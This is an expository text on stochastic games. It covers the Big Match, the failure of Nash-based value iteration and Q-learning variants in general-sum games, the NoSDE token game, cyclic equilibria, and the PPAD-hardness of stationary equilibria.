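Ben can hold Ada to an average of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin in every round. If she stops, she is equally likely to get 1 forever or 0 forever, and if she never stops, she gets 1 in half of the rounds on average.

No stationary strategy guarantees Ada more than 0. If she stops with some fixed positive probability in each round, Ben can always play Right. She is then certain to stop eventually and get 0 forever. If she never stops, Ben can always play Left, and she again gets 0.

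David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found in 1968 that she can nevertheless get as close to 1/2 as she likes by watching Ben's play. She picks a whole number N and keeps count of k, the number of times Ben has played Right minus the number of times he has played Left. In each round she stops with probability

1/(N + k + 1)².

When Ben plays Right often, she earns well and becomes less likely to stop. When he plays Left often, she becomes more likely to stop, and stopping against Left wins her 1 forever. This strategy guarantees her at least N/(2(N + 1)), which is 0.45 for N = 9 and 0.495 for N = 99. A larger N gives a better guarantee but makes her slower to react.

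The value of the Big Match is 1/2, but Ada has no strategy that guarantees it. To guarantee 1/2, she must stop with positive probability in some round if Ben always plays Left, since otherwise she would get 0. Let p be the probability that she stops in the first such round. Ben can play Left before that round, Right in that round, and flip a fair coin in every later round. With probability p Ada gets 0 forever, and otherwise she gets 1/2 on average, so her expected payoff is (1 − p)/2, which is less than 1/2.

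With discounting, she does have an optimal strategy, which is to stop with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) in each round, or just under 1% at γ = 0.99. If all payoffs are multiplied by 1 − γ, the discounted game also has value 1/2. As γ approaches 1, the stopping probability falls to zero, and the limiting strategy of never stopping guarantees nothing.

Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that every zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a long-run value. This value is the limit of the discounted values, each multiplied by 1 − γ, as γ approaches 1. For every ε > 0, each player has a strategy that comes within ε of this value. In each round, Ada plays an optimal strategy for a discounted game, moving the discount factor closer to 1 when she has earned more than the value and further from 1 when she has earned less. In the Big Match, this again makes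 her stop sooner after a run of Lefts. Turn-based games don't need such strategies, because they have stationary, deterministic optimal strategies for the long-run average too.

Given the theorem, a natural way to compute a long-run value is to solve a discounted game with γ close to 1. But for simultaneous-move games, the known bounds require a discount factor doubly exponentially close to 1. Writing down 1 − γ can then take exponentially many digits, so even an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits can take exponential time. Similarly, in games where one player tries to reach a target, near-optimal stationary strategies can require probabilities so small that writing them out takes exponential space.

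Asadi and Chatterjee proved in November 2026 that approximating long-run values is in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Earlier proofs needed a check that could also solve NP problems. If the value is guaranteed to be at least ε above or below a threshold, the problem of deciding whether it is above or below is in both NP and coNP. Condon's problem had been known to be in both classes for decades. The only lower bound they list is that approximation is at least as hard as Condon's problem. Condon's problem now has a polynomial-time algorithm, so that bound is no longer evidence against a fast approximation method.

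Comparing a long-run value with a threshold exactly is harder. Asadi and Chatterjee show that both a yes and a no answer can be expressed as the claim that a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. They also prove that the comparison is at least as hard as PosSLP, which is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem. PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether a short list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from the number 1, produces a positive result. Carrying out the operations to find the sign is impractical, because squaring the number 2 just thirty times in succession already produces a number with more than 300 million digits.

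## Why value iteration breaks when Nash equilibrium replaces the minimax value

General-sum stochastic games have stationary equilibria too. *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (Fink, 1964) proved this for finitely many actions, and *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games* (Takahashi, 1964) proved it for infinitely many under continuity conditions. Neither proof provides a way to compute an equilibrium. The natural method, value iteration with a Nash payoff in place of val, can fail even when the players have two actions each and have to choose in only one state.

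### Existence without an algorithm

Fink's proof starts from an arbitrary stationary profile x. With the others' strategies fixed, each player faces an MDP, and repeated Bellman updates converge to the MDP's values because the update is a contraction. Let φ(x) be the set of profiles in which every player uses an optimal strategy for their own MDP. Then x is a stationary equilibrium exactly when x belongs to φ(x).

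Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such an x because its conditions hold here. The profiles are lists of probabilities, so they form a closed, bounded and convex set. Each φ(x) is nonempty, and it is convex because mixing two optimal actions is also optimal. Finally, if profiles x_k converge to x, and best responses y_k to them converge to y, then y is a best response to x. This holds because a small change in the others' probabilities changes a player's payoffs only slightly.

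At the lake, a profile is a pair of probabilities, Ada's and Ben's, of fishing heavily. Ada is indifferent when Ben's probability is 1/2, so the graph of her best responses rises from 0 to 1 along a vertical segment there. Ben's graph is the same with the axes swapped. The graphs meet at the three equilibria, (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 1).

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that φ has a fixed point but doesn't provide a way to find it. Repeatedly replacing x with a member of φ(x) is the best-response procedure that cycles in matching pennies. The contraction in Fink's proof doesn't help, because it works only while x stays fixed. Takahashi's map updates values with one Bellman step and strategies with best responses, but nothing guarantees that repeating it converges either. *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt Takahashi's argument around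 a continuous function. This made it possible to classify how hard the exact problem is, but such a classification doesn't provide a fast way to solve it.

Zero-sum games escape because val removes the strategies from the problem. Shapley's equation v = Tv has only the values as unknowns.

### Putting a Nash payoff in place of val

We can try to remove the strategies in the same way, by letting each stage game determine them. For every player i, start with a guess v_i and build the stage-game payoffs

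Q_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v_i(s′).

Then find a Nash equilibrium of this one-shot game and make player i's payoff in it the new v_i(s).

If the values stop changing, this method has found a stationary equilibrium. In each state, v_i(s) is then the most that player i can get in the stage game against the others' equilibrium strategies. This is Bellman's equation for the MDP that player i faces when the others' strategies are fixed, and it has only one solution. If an update changes no value by more than δ, the strategies form an ε-equilibrium with ε = 2γδ/(1 − γ), the same bound as in the zero-sum case.

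### Choosing among several equilibria

A stage game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the update isn't fully defined without a rule for choosing one. In *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games*, Kearns, Mansour and Singh call such a rule a Nash selection function, which takes any one-shot game and returns one of its equilibria.

In the earlier game of chicken, the row driver's payoff is 7, 2 or 14/3, depending on the equilibrium. Suppose she can either meet the other driver in the next round or take a detour worth 4. With γ = 0.9, meeting him is worth 6.3, 1.8 or 4.2 to her, so she should take the detour only if the rule selects the equilibrium in which she swerves and he doesn't. The equilibrium selected in one state therefore affects optimal play in the states that lead to it.

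Both drivers must also use the same rule to select an equilibrium. If her software selects the equilibrium in which she goes straight and his selects the one in which he goes straight, they crash and get 0 each. This couldn't happen in a zero-sum game, where combining the players' strategies from different equilibria also gives an equilibrium.

One common rule selects the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) uses a version of this rule in software that checks the behaviour of autonomous systems. In chicken, the rule selects the mixed equilibrium, which has a total payoff of 9.33 against 9 for the others, although the drivers then crash one time in nine. If both drivers got 5 rather than 6 for swerving together, the two unmixed equilibria would tie for the highest total, and the drivers would also need to share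 a tie-breaking rule.

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) object in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that relying on an oracle to coordinate the players' choice of equilibrium assumes away much of the problem. They ask why anyone would use learning for coordination if such an oracle existed.

### A small change in one player's payoffs

A shared rule makes the update well defined, but it doesn't make it a contraction. Suppose that in some state only Ada has a choice, and her two actions lead to these stage payoffs, with hers first:

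| Action | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| First | 1 + ε, 0 |
| Second | 1, 10 |

She plays First if ε is slightly above zero, which gives Ben 0, and Second if ε is slightly below zero, which gives him 10. The stage game has only one equilibrium in either case, so every selection rule gives these values. Moving ε from −0.001 to 0.001 changes one entry by 0.002 and Ben's value by 10. Discounting can't fix this, because multiplying the jump by γ makes it smaller but doesn't remove it.

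Ada's value is the larger of 1 + ε and 1, so it never changes by more than ε does. Ben's value jumps because his payoff depends heavily on a choice that barely affects hers.

In a zero-sum game, Ben's payoffs would have to be −1 − ε and −1. When Ada is nearly indifferent between two outcomes, Ben is too, so her choice has little effect on his payoff. The same is true if the players always receive equal rewards.

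In larger games, the proof that val is non-expansive does not carry over to Nash equilibrium. The proof relies on the row player being able to keep her old strategy after a small change in payoffs and still secure nearly her old value against any opponent. In a general-sum game, her old strategy is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as before if her opponent also keeps his. His payoffs have changed too, so he may play a completely different strategy in the new equilibrium.

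The lake has the same kind of jump. Suppose both players think a full lake is worth f and a depleted one d. Fishing heavily gains each of them 1 now and loses 0.4(f − d) later, so both should fish heavily if f − d is below 2.5 and lightly if it is above. With d = 5, a guess of f = 7.49 leads to heavy fishing and a new value of 7.00 for the full lake. A guess of 7.51 leads to light fishing and a new value of 8.01, so a gap of 0.02 between the guesses grows to about 1.

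The updates converge in the lake example, but their limit depends on the starting values, which can't happen with a contraction. From f = d = 0, both players fish heavily in the first update and lightly in every later one, and f climbs to 10. From f = 2 and d = 0, they fish heavily in every update, and f settles at 6.43.

### Updates that never settle

Losing the contraction doesn't by itself prove that the method fails, since an update can converge for other reasons. Kearns and colleagues report a counterexample that settles the matter. It works against any fixed selection rule, so a cleverer choice among equilibria can't rescue the method. And the updates produce, infinitely often, strategies that are not even approximately an equilibrium. (They left the construction to a longer version of their paper.)

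A game with one state and an end state is enough to show this behaviour when the values start at zero. Ada and Ben each choose Rest or Push, and γ is 0.8:

| | Rest | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 4, 4, play ends | −1, 3, play continues with probability 1/2 |
| Push | 3, −1, play continues with probability 1/2 | −2, −2, play continues |

Whatever the other player does, pushing lowers a player's immediate payoff by 1 and raises the probability of another round by 1/2. If the player values another round at v, the higher probability is worth 0.4v, so pushing is better when v is above 2.5.

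If v starts at 0 for both players, both rest, and the new value is 4. Another round now looks attractive, so both push, and the value becomes −2 + 0.8 × 4 = 1.2. At that value, another round no longer looks worth pushing for, so both rest and the value returns to 4. The updates alternate between 4 and 1.2 forever. Each player has a strictly better action in every one of these stage games, so each game has only one equilibrium, and no rule for choosing among equilibria can break the cycle.

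Neither pair of strategies is close to an equilibrium. If both players always rest, each gets 4, but a player who always pushed instead would get 5. If both always push, each gets −10, but a player who switched to Rest would get −1.67. The game does have stationary equilibria, but the update started at zero reaches none of them. In one, each player pushes with probability 3/8 and the game is worth 2.5 to each. In the other two, one player always pushes and gets 5, while the other always rests and gets −1.67.

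Value iteration with Nash equilibrium can fail even when players take turns. In *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman give a turn-based game with two states and only one stationary equilibrium. They prove that no rule for selecting equilibria makes updates starting from zero converge to that equilibrium's values.

They also measured how often the method fails on random games with γ = 0.75 and rewards between 0 and 99. They generated a thousand turn-based games for each combination of two to five states and two to ten actions. Of the games in which the updates failed to find a stationary equilibrium, nearly half had no deterministic one, but the rest did. Failure became more common as simultaneous-move games grew, because the updates had more chances to cycle in some states. In 26% of the simultaneous-move games with ten states and three actions per player,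 none of the eight rules they tried found a stationary equilibrium.

### A known last round

The same calculation gives an exact equilibrium if the players know when the game will end. Kearns and colleagues prove this by induction for every selection rule. In the last round, only immediate rewards matter, so the players should play an equilibrium of a one-shot game. Now suppose the method has found an equilibrium for the last t rounds. With one more round to go, each entry of the stage game is the payoff the players will get if they choose those actions now and follow that equilibrium afterwards. No player can gain by deviating now, because the rule selects an equilibrium of this stage game, and no player can gain by deviating later, because the strategies for the last t rounds are already an equilibrium.

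In the Rest–Push game, this means resting when an odd number of rounds remain and pushing when an even number remain. The values 4 and 1.2 are correct for those players. They are a problem only when we try to derive a stationary strategy from them, because the correct action keeps changing with the number of rounds left. In a zero-sum game, the values converge as the number of remaining rounds grows.

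Backward induction also produces an ε-equilibrium of the infinite game if strategies may depend on the round number. The players follow the equilibrium of the T-round game for T rounds and then play arbitrarily. If no reward exceeds M in absolute value, a player can gain at most 2γ^T M/(1 − γ) by deviating, all of it from rounds after T. For the Rest–Push game, T = 38 is enough to bring this bound below 0.01.

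For games with too many states to list, Kearns and colleagues estimate each stage game by sampling possible next states from a simulator and repeating the process from each sample until the horizon. The work needed to choose an action doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Both players have to use the results of the same run, because separate runs would produce slightly different stage games, which can have very different equilibria.

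### Nash-Q

Several learning methods put samples from play into this kind of update, as minimax-Q does with Shapley's. The best known is Nash-Q, which Junling Hu and Michael Wellman proposed in 1998. After the players choose a in state s and reach s′, it sets

Q_i(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_i(s, a) + α [ r_i + γ Nash_i(Q_1(s′, ·), …, Q_n(s′, ·)) ],

where Nash_i is player i's payoff in the selected equilibrium. A learner has to keep such a table for every player, so it must observe the other players' rewards as well as their actions.

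Hu and Wellman proved convergence for games whose stage games always have an equilibrium that is either a global optimum, where every player gets their highest payoff in the stage game, or a saddle point, where each player would benefit if the other deviated. These conditions help because they make a player's value depend only on that player's own payoffs. At a global optimum, the value is the player's largest payoff. At a saddle point, it is the payoff the player can guarantee, since any deviation by the opponent would only raise it. Both the largest payoff and the guaranteed payoff are non-expansive functions of the player's payoffs.

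The 1998 proof allowed stage games of both kinds in the same game, and that was a mistake. Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found a counterexample to its contraction lemma. With ε = 0.1, it compares these payoffs:

| Actions | True payoffs | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 1, 1 | 1.1, 1.1 |
| Top, Right | 0.8, 1.1 | 0.9, 1 |
| Bottom, Left | 1.1, 0.8 | 1, 0.9 |
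| Bottom, Right | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8 |

Every estimate is within 0.1 of the true value. The true game has a saddle point at Bottom and Right, worth 0.9 to each player, while the estimated game has a global optimum at Top and Left, worth 1.1. Errors of at most 0.1 in the entries therefore produce an error of 0.2 in the value of the game. After an update, a state that leads to this game has an error of 0.2γ, which is larger than the original 0.1 if γ is above 1/2.

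The lemma holds if all the stage games are of the same kind, including those built from the true equilibrium values. But a learner can't check this in advance, and Bowling points out that an update can turn a stage game that satisfies the condition into one that doesn't. Shoham and colleagues add that natural examples of games that satisfy it are hard to find, apart from zero-sum games and games in which all players receive the same payoff.

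The convergence conditions for Nash Q-learning are sufficient but not necessary. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) tested the method on two small grid games whose stage games violated these conditions. Learning always converged in the first game, where all equilibria have the same Q-values. It sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three different sets of equilibrium Q-values.

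### Friend-or-foe and correlated-Q

*Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) gives each of the two special cases its own update rule. A player who treats the other player as a friend updates with the largest entry in her own table, assuming he will always help her reach it. If she treats him as a foe, she updates with the minimax value of her own table, as in minimax-Q. She doesn't need to know his rewards or have a rule for selecting an equilibrium, and her values converge because both updates are contractions. But she must be told whether he is a friend or a foe, and the resulting strategies might not form an equilibrium.

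In the lake game, both rules happen to reach an equilibrium. Players who treat each other as friends fish lightly and get 10 each from a full lake, while players who treat each other as foes fish heavily and get 6.43 each, the worst of the three equilibria.

In the Rest–Push game, the friend rule and the foe rule both fail. Under the friend rule, Ada pushes because she expects Ben to rest, which would be worth 5 to her. Ben pushes for the same reason, and they get −10 each. Under the foe rule, each rests to guard against a partner who always pushes. They get 4 each, though either could get 5 by pushing. Kearns and colleagues prove that the cautious version of value iteration converges in every general-sum game to strategies that secure each player's guaranteed payoff. In this game, those strategies have both players rest.

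Correlated-Q uses a correlated equilibrium instead. A referee draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and tells each player only their own action, and neither player gains by disobeying. In chicken, the referee can tell both drivers to swerve with probability 1/2, and tell each driver to go straight while the other swerves with probability 1/4. Each driver's expected payoff is then 5.25, compared with 4.67 in the mixed Nash equilibrium, and they never crash. The conditions on the distribution are linear, so a linear program can find the correlated equilibrium with, for example, the highest total payoff or the highest payoff for the worse-off player.

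The players still have to agree on one of these objectives, and they need the referee's signal whenever they play. Shoham and colleagues see no reason to expect such a signal to be available.

Correlation doesn't remove the jumps. Only Ada acts in the state where she chooses between (1 + ε, 0) and (1, 10), so the referee has nobody to coordinate with her, and she won't follow advice to play a strictly worse action. The Rest–Push updates cycle as before for the same reason. In *Correlated Q-Learning*, Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005) found that the method learned correlated equilibria on a standard set of test games. Their convergence proofs cover only certain variants, and only in zero-sum games and games of common interest.

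All these methods also rely on players being able to work out their strategies from good enough Q-values. But Zinkevich and colleagues' turn-based game shows that even the exact Q-values of a stationary equilibrium may not determine its strategies.

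## A two-state game whose equilibrium cannot be read from its values

The turn-based game that Zinkevich and colleagues constructed has two states, and each player has a choice in only one of them. We can picture a token that Ada holds in the first state and Ben in the second. Whoever holds it either keeps it for another round or sends it to the other player. The rewards are:

| | Ada gets | Ben gets |
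|---|---|---|
| Ada keeps | 1 | 0 |
| Ada sends | 0 | 3 |
| Ben keeps | 3 | 1 |
| Ben sends | 0 | 0 |

The discount factor is 3/4. Chance plays no part in the transitions, and both players always know who has the token.

### Why both players have to randomise

If Ada always sends the token, keeping it forever is worth 1/(1 − ¾) = 4 to Ben, while always sending it back is worth about 5.14, because he then earns 3 in every second round. He therefore sends. But if Ben always sends, Ada earns nothing by sending and 4 by keeping, so she keeps. If Ada always keeps, Ben earns nothing by sending, so he keeps too. And if Ben always keeps, sending is worth 9 to Ada, because she earns 3 in every later round, so she sends again.

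This cycle runs through all four pairs of pure stationary strategies, and in each pair one player gains by switching, so none is an equilibrium. There is also no stationary equilibrium in which only one player randomises, because each player has a strictly better action against either pure strategy of the other. Both players must therefore randomise in any stationary equilibrium, and a player does so only if both actions are equally good.

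For Ada, holding the token must then be worth 4, because she could keep it forever. Sending it pays nothing now, so it is also worth 4 only if Ben's holding the token is worth 4/(¾) = 16/3 to her. If Ben sends with probability q, his holding it is worth

q (0 + ¾ × 4) + (1 − q)(3 + ¾ × 16/3) = 7 − 4q

to her, which equals 16/3 when q = 5/12. The same argument for Ben makes his own state worth 4 to him and Ada's state worth 16/3. If Ada sends with probability p, her state is worth 4 + 2p to him, so p = 2/3. Each step is forced, so this is the only stationary equilibrium.

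Zinkevich and colleagues find it surprising that this game requires randomness, because people usually associate randomness with bluffing, and neither player has anything to hide. In a turn-based zero-sum game both players have pure optimal strategies, but in this general-sum game each player randomises to keep the other indifferent.

### What the action values leave out

The equilibrium action values, or Q-values, are the players' payoffs from an action followed by equilibrium play. In the token game they are:

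| | Worth to Ada | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ada keeps | 4 | 4 |
| Ada sends | 4 | 6 |
| Ben keeps | 7 | 4 |
| Ben sends | 3 | 4 |

Sending and keeping are both worth 4 to Ada, so she has no reason to prefer one probability of sending to another. Her choice of probability affects Ben, who gets 6 if she sends and 4 if she keeps. He wants to send if she sends more than 2/3 of the time, and to keep if she sends less often. Ben is likewise indifferent between two actions that are worth 7 and 3 to Ada.

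In an MDP, the decision maker can choose any of the actions tied for the best value, because no other player's behaviour depends on the choice. The same is true in a turn-based zero-sum game, because Ben is indifferent whenever Ada is. In both cases, a player can read an optimal strategy from the action values.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the equilibrium strategies of a general-sum game from its equilibrium action values. Their theorem covers NoSDE ("no stationary deterministic equilibrium") games, which they define as two-player, turn-based games with two states, at most two actions in each state, deterministic transitions and no deterministic stationary equilibrium. Each NoSDE game has exactly one stationary equilibrium. For each, there is another NoSDE game with the same equilibrium action values but different equilibrium strategies and state values.

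The token game shows how the proof works. Suppose Ada's reward rises by x for every action that leaves Ben holding the token, namely her sending it and his keeping it. Her action values stay the same if the state where Ben holds the token becomes worth 4x/3 less to her, because the discounted loss is then x. That state is worth 7 − 4q to her, so its value falls by 4x/3 when Ben raises q, his probability of sending, by x/3. Ben's rewards haven't changed, so Ada still keeps him indifferent by sending with probability 2/3.

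With x = 1, for example, Ben sends with probability 3/4 instead of 5/12. When Ben holds the token, the game is worth 4 to Ada instead of 5.33, but all eight numbers in the table of action values stay the same. The best responses still form the same cycle, so this equilibrium is again the only stationary one. *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2005) gives this family of games for every x between −1 and 7/4, so infinitely many games have the same table.

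A rule that uses only the table must choose the same strategies in all of these games, but those strategies are an equilibrium in at most one. If the players use the strategies for x = 1 in the original game, Ada can expect only 1.97 when she holds the token, although she could get 4 by keeping it. Nash-Q and correlated-Q both use such rules. In a turn-based game, both choose the action with the highest value for the player who moves, and they can differ only in how they break ties.

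### What the state values add

Zinkevich and colleagues suggest in a footnote that an algorithm might avoid the problem by keeping state values as well. In the token game this is enough. If we know that Ben's holding the token is worth 16/3 to Ada, the equation 7 − 4q = 16/3 gives his probability. (Someone who knows the rewards can also recover this number from the table, by subtracting Ada's reward for sending from the value of sending and dividing by the discount factor.)

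*On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) shows that, in every two-player turn-based game, linear programming can use the state values of a stationary equilibrium to find an equilibrium with those values. The method allows each player only the actions with the highest value and looks for probabilities that produce the other player's state values. These conditions are linear in the probabilities. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) uses a similar linear program for any number of players. When the state values are slightly wrong, that program returns an ε-equilibrium.

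Garrido-Merchán concludes from the 2005 theorem and a separate hardness result that dynamic programming has no counterpart in general-sum stochastic games. The theorem alone supports only the narrower conclusion that action values are not enough to determine a stationary equilibrium. State values are enough in turn-based games, but an algorithm has to find them first, and value iteration started at zero doesn't converge to them in the token game.

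Later experiments on the same game produced the correct action values but often the wrong strategies. In *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2019) put a no-regret algorithm in each state and tried six such algorithms. A no-regret algorithm adjusts its probabilities so that, in the long run, its average reward is at least as high as any fixed action would have earned. The average action values approached the equilibrium values under all six, but only two brought Ada's probability of sending to 2/3. Under the other four, her average probability settled elsewhere while her current strategy kept cycling.

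The two successes are consistent with the theorem because these algorithms choose probabilities using the whole history of action values, and two games with the same final values can have different histories. But Kash and colleagues have no proof that either algorithm converges in such games. One of the algorithms is designed to count the latest values twice, but in a test of different weights it converged only when it counted them four or more times.

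### Cyclic equilibria

Zinkevich and colleagues propose a different goal for value iteration, the cyclic equilibrium. The players go through a fixed list of stationary profiles, one per round, and return to the start when they reach the end. No player can gain by deviating at any point in the list, whatever the state. A stationary equilibrium is a cyclic equilibrium whose list has one entry.

(Cyclic equilibria were not new. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (1997), in *Cyclic Markov Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, had described a three-player game in which they are the only equilibria. That can't happen with discounting, because Fink's theorem guarantees a stationary equilibrium as well.)

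In the token game, value iteration from zero soon begins to repeat five pairs of pure strategies. It works backwards from the last round, so the players must use the pairs in reverse order. In the cyclic equilibrium that results, holding the token is worth the following amounts:

| Stage | Ada | Ben | Worth to Ada when she holds it | Worth to Ben when he holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | send | 6.12 | 4.66 |
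| 2 | send | send | 6.82 | 4.71 |
| 3 | send | keep | 6.10 | 4.28 |
| 4 | keep | keep | 5.19 | 4.37 |
| 5 | keep | keep | 5.59 | 4.49 |

The closest decision is Ada's at stage 4. If she sends the token, Ben keeps it at stage 5, which gives her 3, and sends it back at stage 1. If she waits, she earns 1 in each of those three rounds. Either way she holds the token at stage 2. Waiting is worth 1 + 0.75 + 0.5625 = 2.3125 over the three rounds, and sending is worth 0.75 × 3 = 2.25, so she waits. In a stationary equilibrium she couldn't make this calculation, because she wouldn't know when Ben was about to send.

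Wherever play starts, it soon settles into a five-round cycle. Ada sends the token at stage 2, and Ben keeps it for three rounds and then sends it back. Ada earns 9 and Ben 6 per cycle, an average of 1.8 and 1.2 per round. In the stationary equilibrium, their long-run averages are 1.21 and 1.13.

Value iteration finds such an equilibrium whenever its values repeat exactly. Each stage game then uses the true payoffs from the next stage as its continuation values, so no player can gain by deviating. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that if the selection rule picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, the values repeat after finitely many updates in every NoSDE game, from any starting values. In other games, the values stay within a bounded range, so value iteration must eventually produce two lists of values that are close to each other, and the strategies between them form an approximate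 cyclic equilibrium. But the argument gives no useful limit on how long this takes or how long the cycle will be.

Their experiments on random games usually found short cycles. They ran 1,000 updates on each game and looked for cycles of at most 100 profiles in which all values repeated to within 0.0001. Value iteration reached such a cycle in 99.99% of the turn-based games. In simultaneous-move games, the rule that selects the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff reached a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time, much more often than it reached a stationary one. All these games used a discount factor of 0.75, which favours short cycles.

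### The cost of keeping a clock

In a cyclic equilibrium, unlike in a stationary one, the players need a shared clock. Suppose Ada holds the token at stage 1 but Ben's clock is one stage behind hers. She still sends the token at stage 2, but Ben sends it straight back instead of keeping it for three rounds. Her expected payoff falls from 6.12 to 2.28, which is less than the 4 she could get by ignoring the clock and always keeping the token. In simultaneous-move games, players in a cyclic correlated equilibrium also need a referee to draw their actions at every stage.

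The payoffs also depend on the stage at which play starts. If Ada holds the token at stage 4, Ben has to wait while she keeps it for three rounds, and his expected payoff is 2.62. In the stationary equilibrium, his expected payoff is 5.33 whenever she holds the token.

In return, the players in the token game no longer need to randomise. Jin and colleagues show that every turn-based game has a pure ε-equilibrium if strategies may depend on the round number. Backward induction finds one, and the computation required grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), up to a logarithmic factor. In 2005, Greenwald and colleagues listed as an open question whether every turn-based game has an exact cyclic equilibrium in pure strategies.

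The list can also become very long when players are patient. In a second game, Ada and Ben take turns choosing to send, which gives no reward, or quit, which ends the game. If Ada quits, she gets 1 and Ben loses 2. If Ben quits, she gets 2 and he loses 1. Zinkevich and colleagues found a cyclic equilibrium with 4 profiles at γ = 2/3, 8 at γ = 0.9 and 693,149 at γ = 0.999999. In nearly all of the 693,149 profiles, both players send. Ada prefers waiting for Ben to quit over quitting herself until the delay halves the value of the 2 she would get, which takes about 693,147 rounds at that discount factor. The same game also has a stationary equilibrium, described by just two numbers, in which each player quits with a probability of about two in a million.

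## The computational complexity of stationary equilibrium in general-sum games

Value iteration fails in general-sum games, and complexity theory gives evidence that no other method can find stationary equilibria quickly. A polynomial-time algorithm for stationary equilibria would also give one for every problem in PPAD, a class Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994. One of the hardest problems in PPAD is computing a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

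NP-hardness is the more familiar evidence of intractability, but finding an ε-equilibrium is probably not NP-hard. An ε-equilibrium always exists, and checking one only requires solving one MDP per player. If finding a solution that always exists and is easy to check were NP-hard, NP would equal coNP, which few researchers believe.

### A path that must end somewhere

The problem that defines PPAD is called End of the Line. It can be described as a building with one room for every string of n binary digits, where two short programs determine the one-way corridors. Given any room, the first program outputs the next room and the second outputs the previous one. A corridor runs from room u to room w only if the first program outputs w for u and the second outputs u for w, so each room has at most one way in and one way out. Room 00…0 has a way out but no way in. The task is to find another room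 that has a way in or a way out, but not both.

Such a room must exist. Corridors never merge, so a walk that starts in room 00…0 can't return to a room it has already visited and must eventually stop. But it may first pass through nearly all 2^n rooms. With n = 100 and a billion steps per second, that would take about 40 trillion years. Nobody knows a shortcut that works for every pair of programs.

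A search problem is in PPAD if a polynomial-time translation turns it into End of the Line. It is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates into it, and PPAD-complete if both are true.

Such walks are relevant to equilibria because equilibria are fixed points. Brouwer's theorem states that every continuous function from a triangle to itself maps some point to itself. One proof cuts the triangle into many small ones and labels each corner 1, 2 or 3 according to the direction in which the function moves it. If a small triangle has all three labels, the function moves nearby points in conflicting directions, and because it is continuous, it can move them only slightly. To find such a triangle, the proof treats every edge between a 1 and a 2 as a door. A small triangle with all three labels has one door, and any other has two or none. The labels are arranged so that only one door leads in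 from outside. Someone who enters there never has to choose between doors and can stop only in a triangle with all three labels. The number of small triangles grows exponentially with the number of digits of accuracy, so this walk can also be extremely long.

### Why turn-based games looked easier

If players move simultaneously, hardness follows from the hardness of one-shot games. In a stochastic game with a single state, a player's current action has no effect on what happens later when the others use stationary strategies. The stationary equilibria are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria of the one-shot game played in that state. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and Chen, Deng and Teng extended the result to two players.

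The same argument does not show that turn-based games are hard, because in a turn-based game with one state, only one player has a choice, and she takes the action with the highest reward. With more states but a known last round, backward induction finds an equilibrium in polynomial time, because each step only compares one player's actions. If the game is zero-sum and the discount factor is fixed, policy iteration takes polynomial time even without a last round. Finding stationary equilibria in general-sum turn-based games is nevertheless PPAD-hard.

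### Approximate equilibria are in PPAD

A fixed-point problem is in PPAD if its solutions can be obtained from approximate fixed points of a continuous function that is quick to compute and doesn't change too steeply. Fink's best-response map isn't continuous in this sense, because best responses can change abruptly. Jin and colleagues proved that finding stationary ε-equilibria is in PPAD for any number of players, as did Xiaotie Deng and colleagues in 2022.

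Membership was not obvious, because a player's payoff is a curved function of her probabilities. At the lake, suppose that Ben always fishes lightly and Ada fishes heavily with probability x. A full lake is then worth

(2 + x) / (0.2 + 0.133x)

to her. This falls from 10 at x = 0 to 9 at x = 1, but at x = 1/2 it is 9.375 rather than 9.5. If a player varies her probabilities in several states at once, her payoff may be neither convex nor concave. Jin and colleagues note that general-sum games with nonconvex payoffs are suspected to be harder than PPAD. Stochastic games have a useful property that such games may lack. As a player's probability in a single state moves from one action to another, her payoff never changes direction, and its slope stays between fixed limits. Jin and colleagues use this property in many of their proofs.

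### Two proofs of hardness

*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that finding stationary ε-equilibria of turn-based games is PPAD-hard even with two players, a discount factor of 1/2 and some constant ε > 0. Jin and colleagues proved hardness for games with many players, each of whom controls one state and has nonzero rewards in at most four states.

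Both proofs start from generalized circuits, which Chen, Deng and Teng had used for one-shot games. A generalized circuit consists of variables between 0 and 1 and gates that relate them, for instance by making one variable the sum of two others. The gates may form loops, and each relation only has to hold up to a small error. Aviad Rubinstein had shown that finding suitable values is PPAD-hard for some constant error but did not say how large, so the ε in the results for games was also unspecified. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) have since shown, in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, that the problem is PPAD-complete for every constant error below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time from 1/6 upwards.

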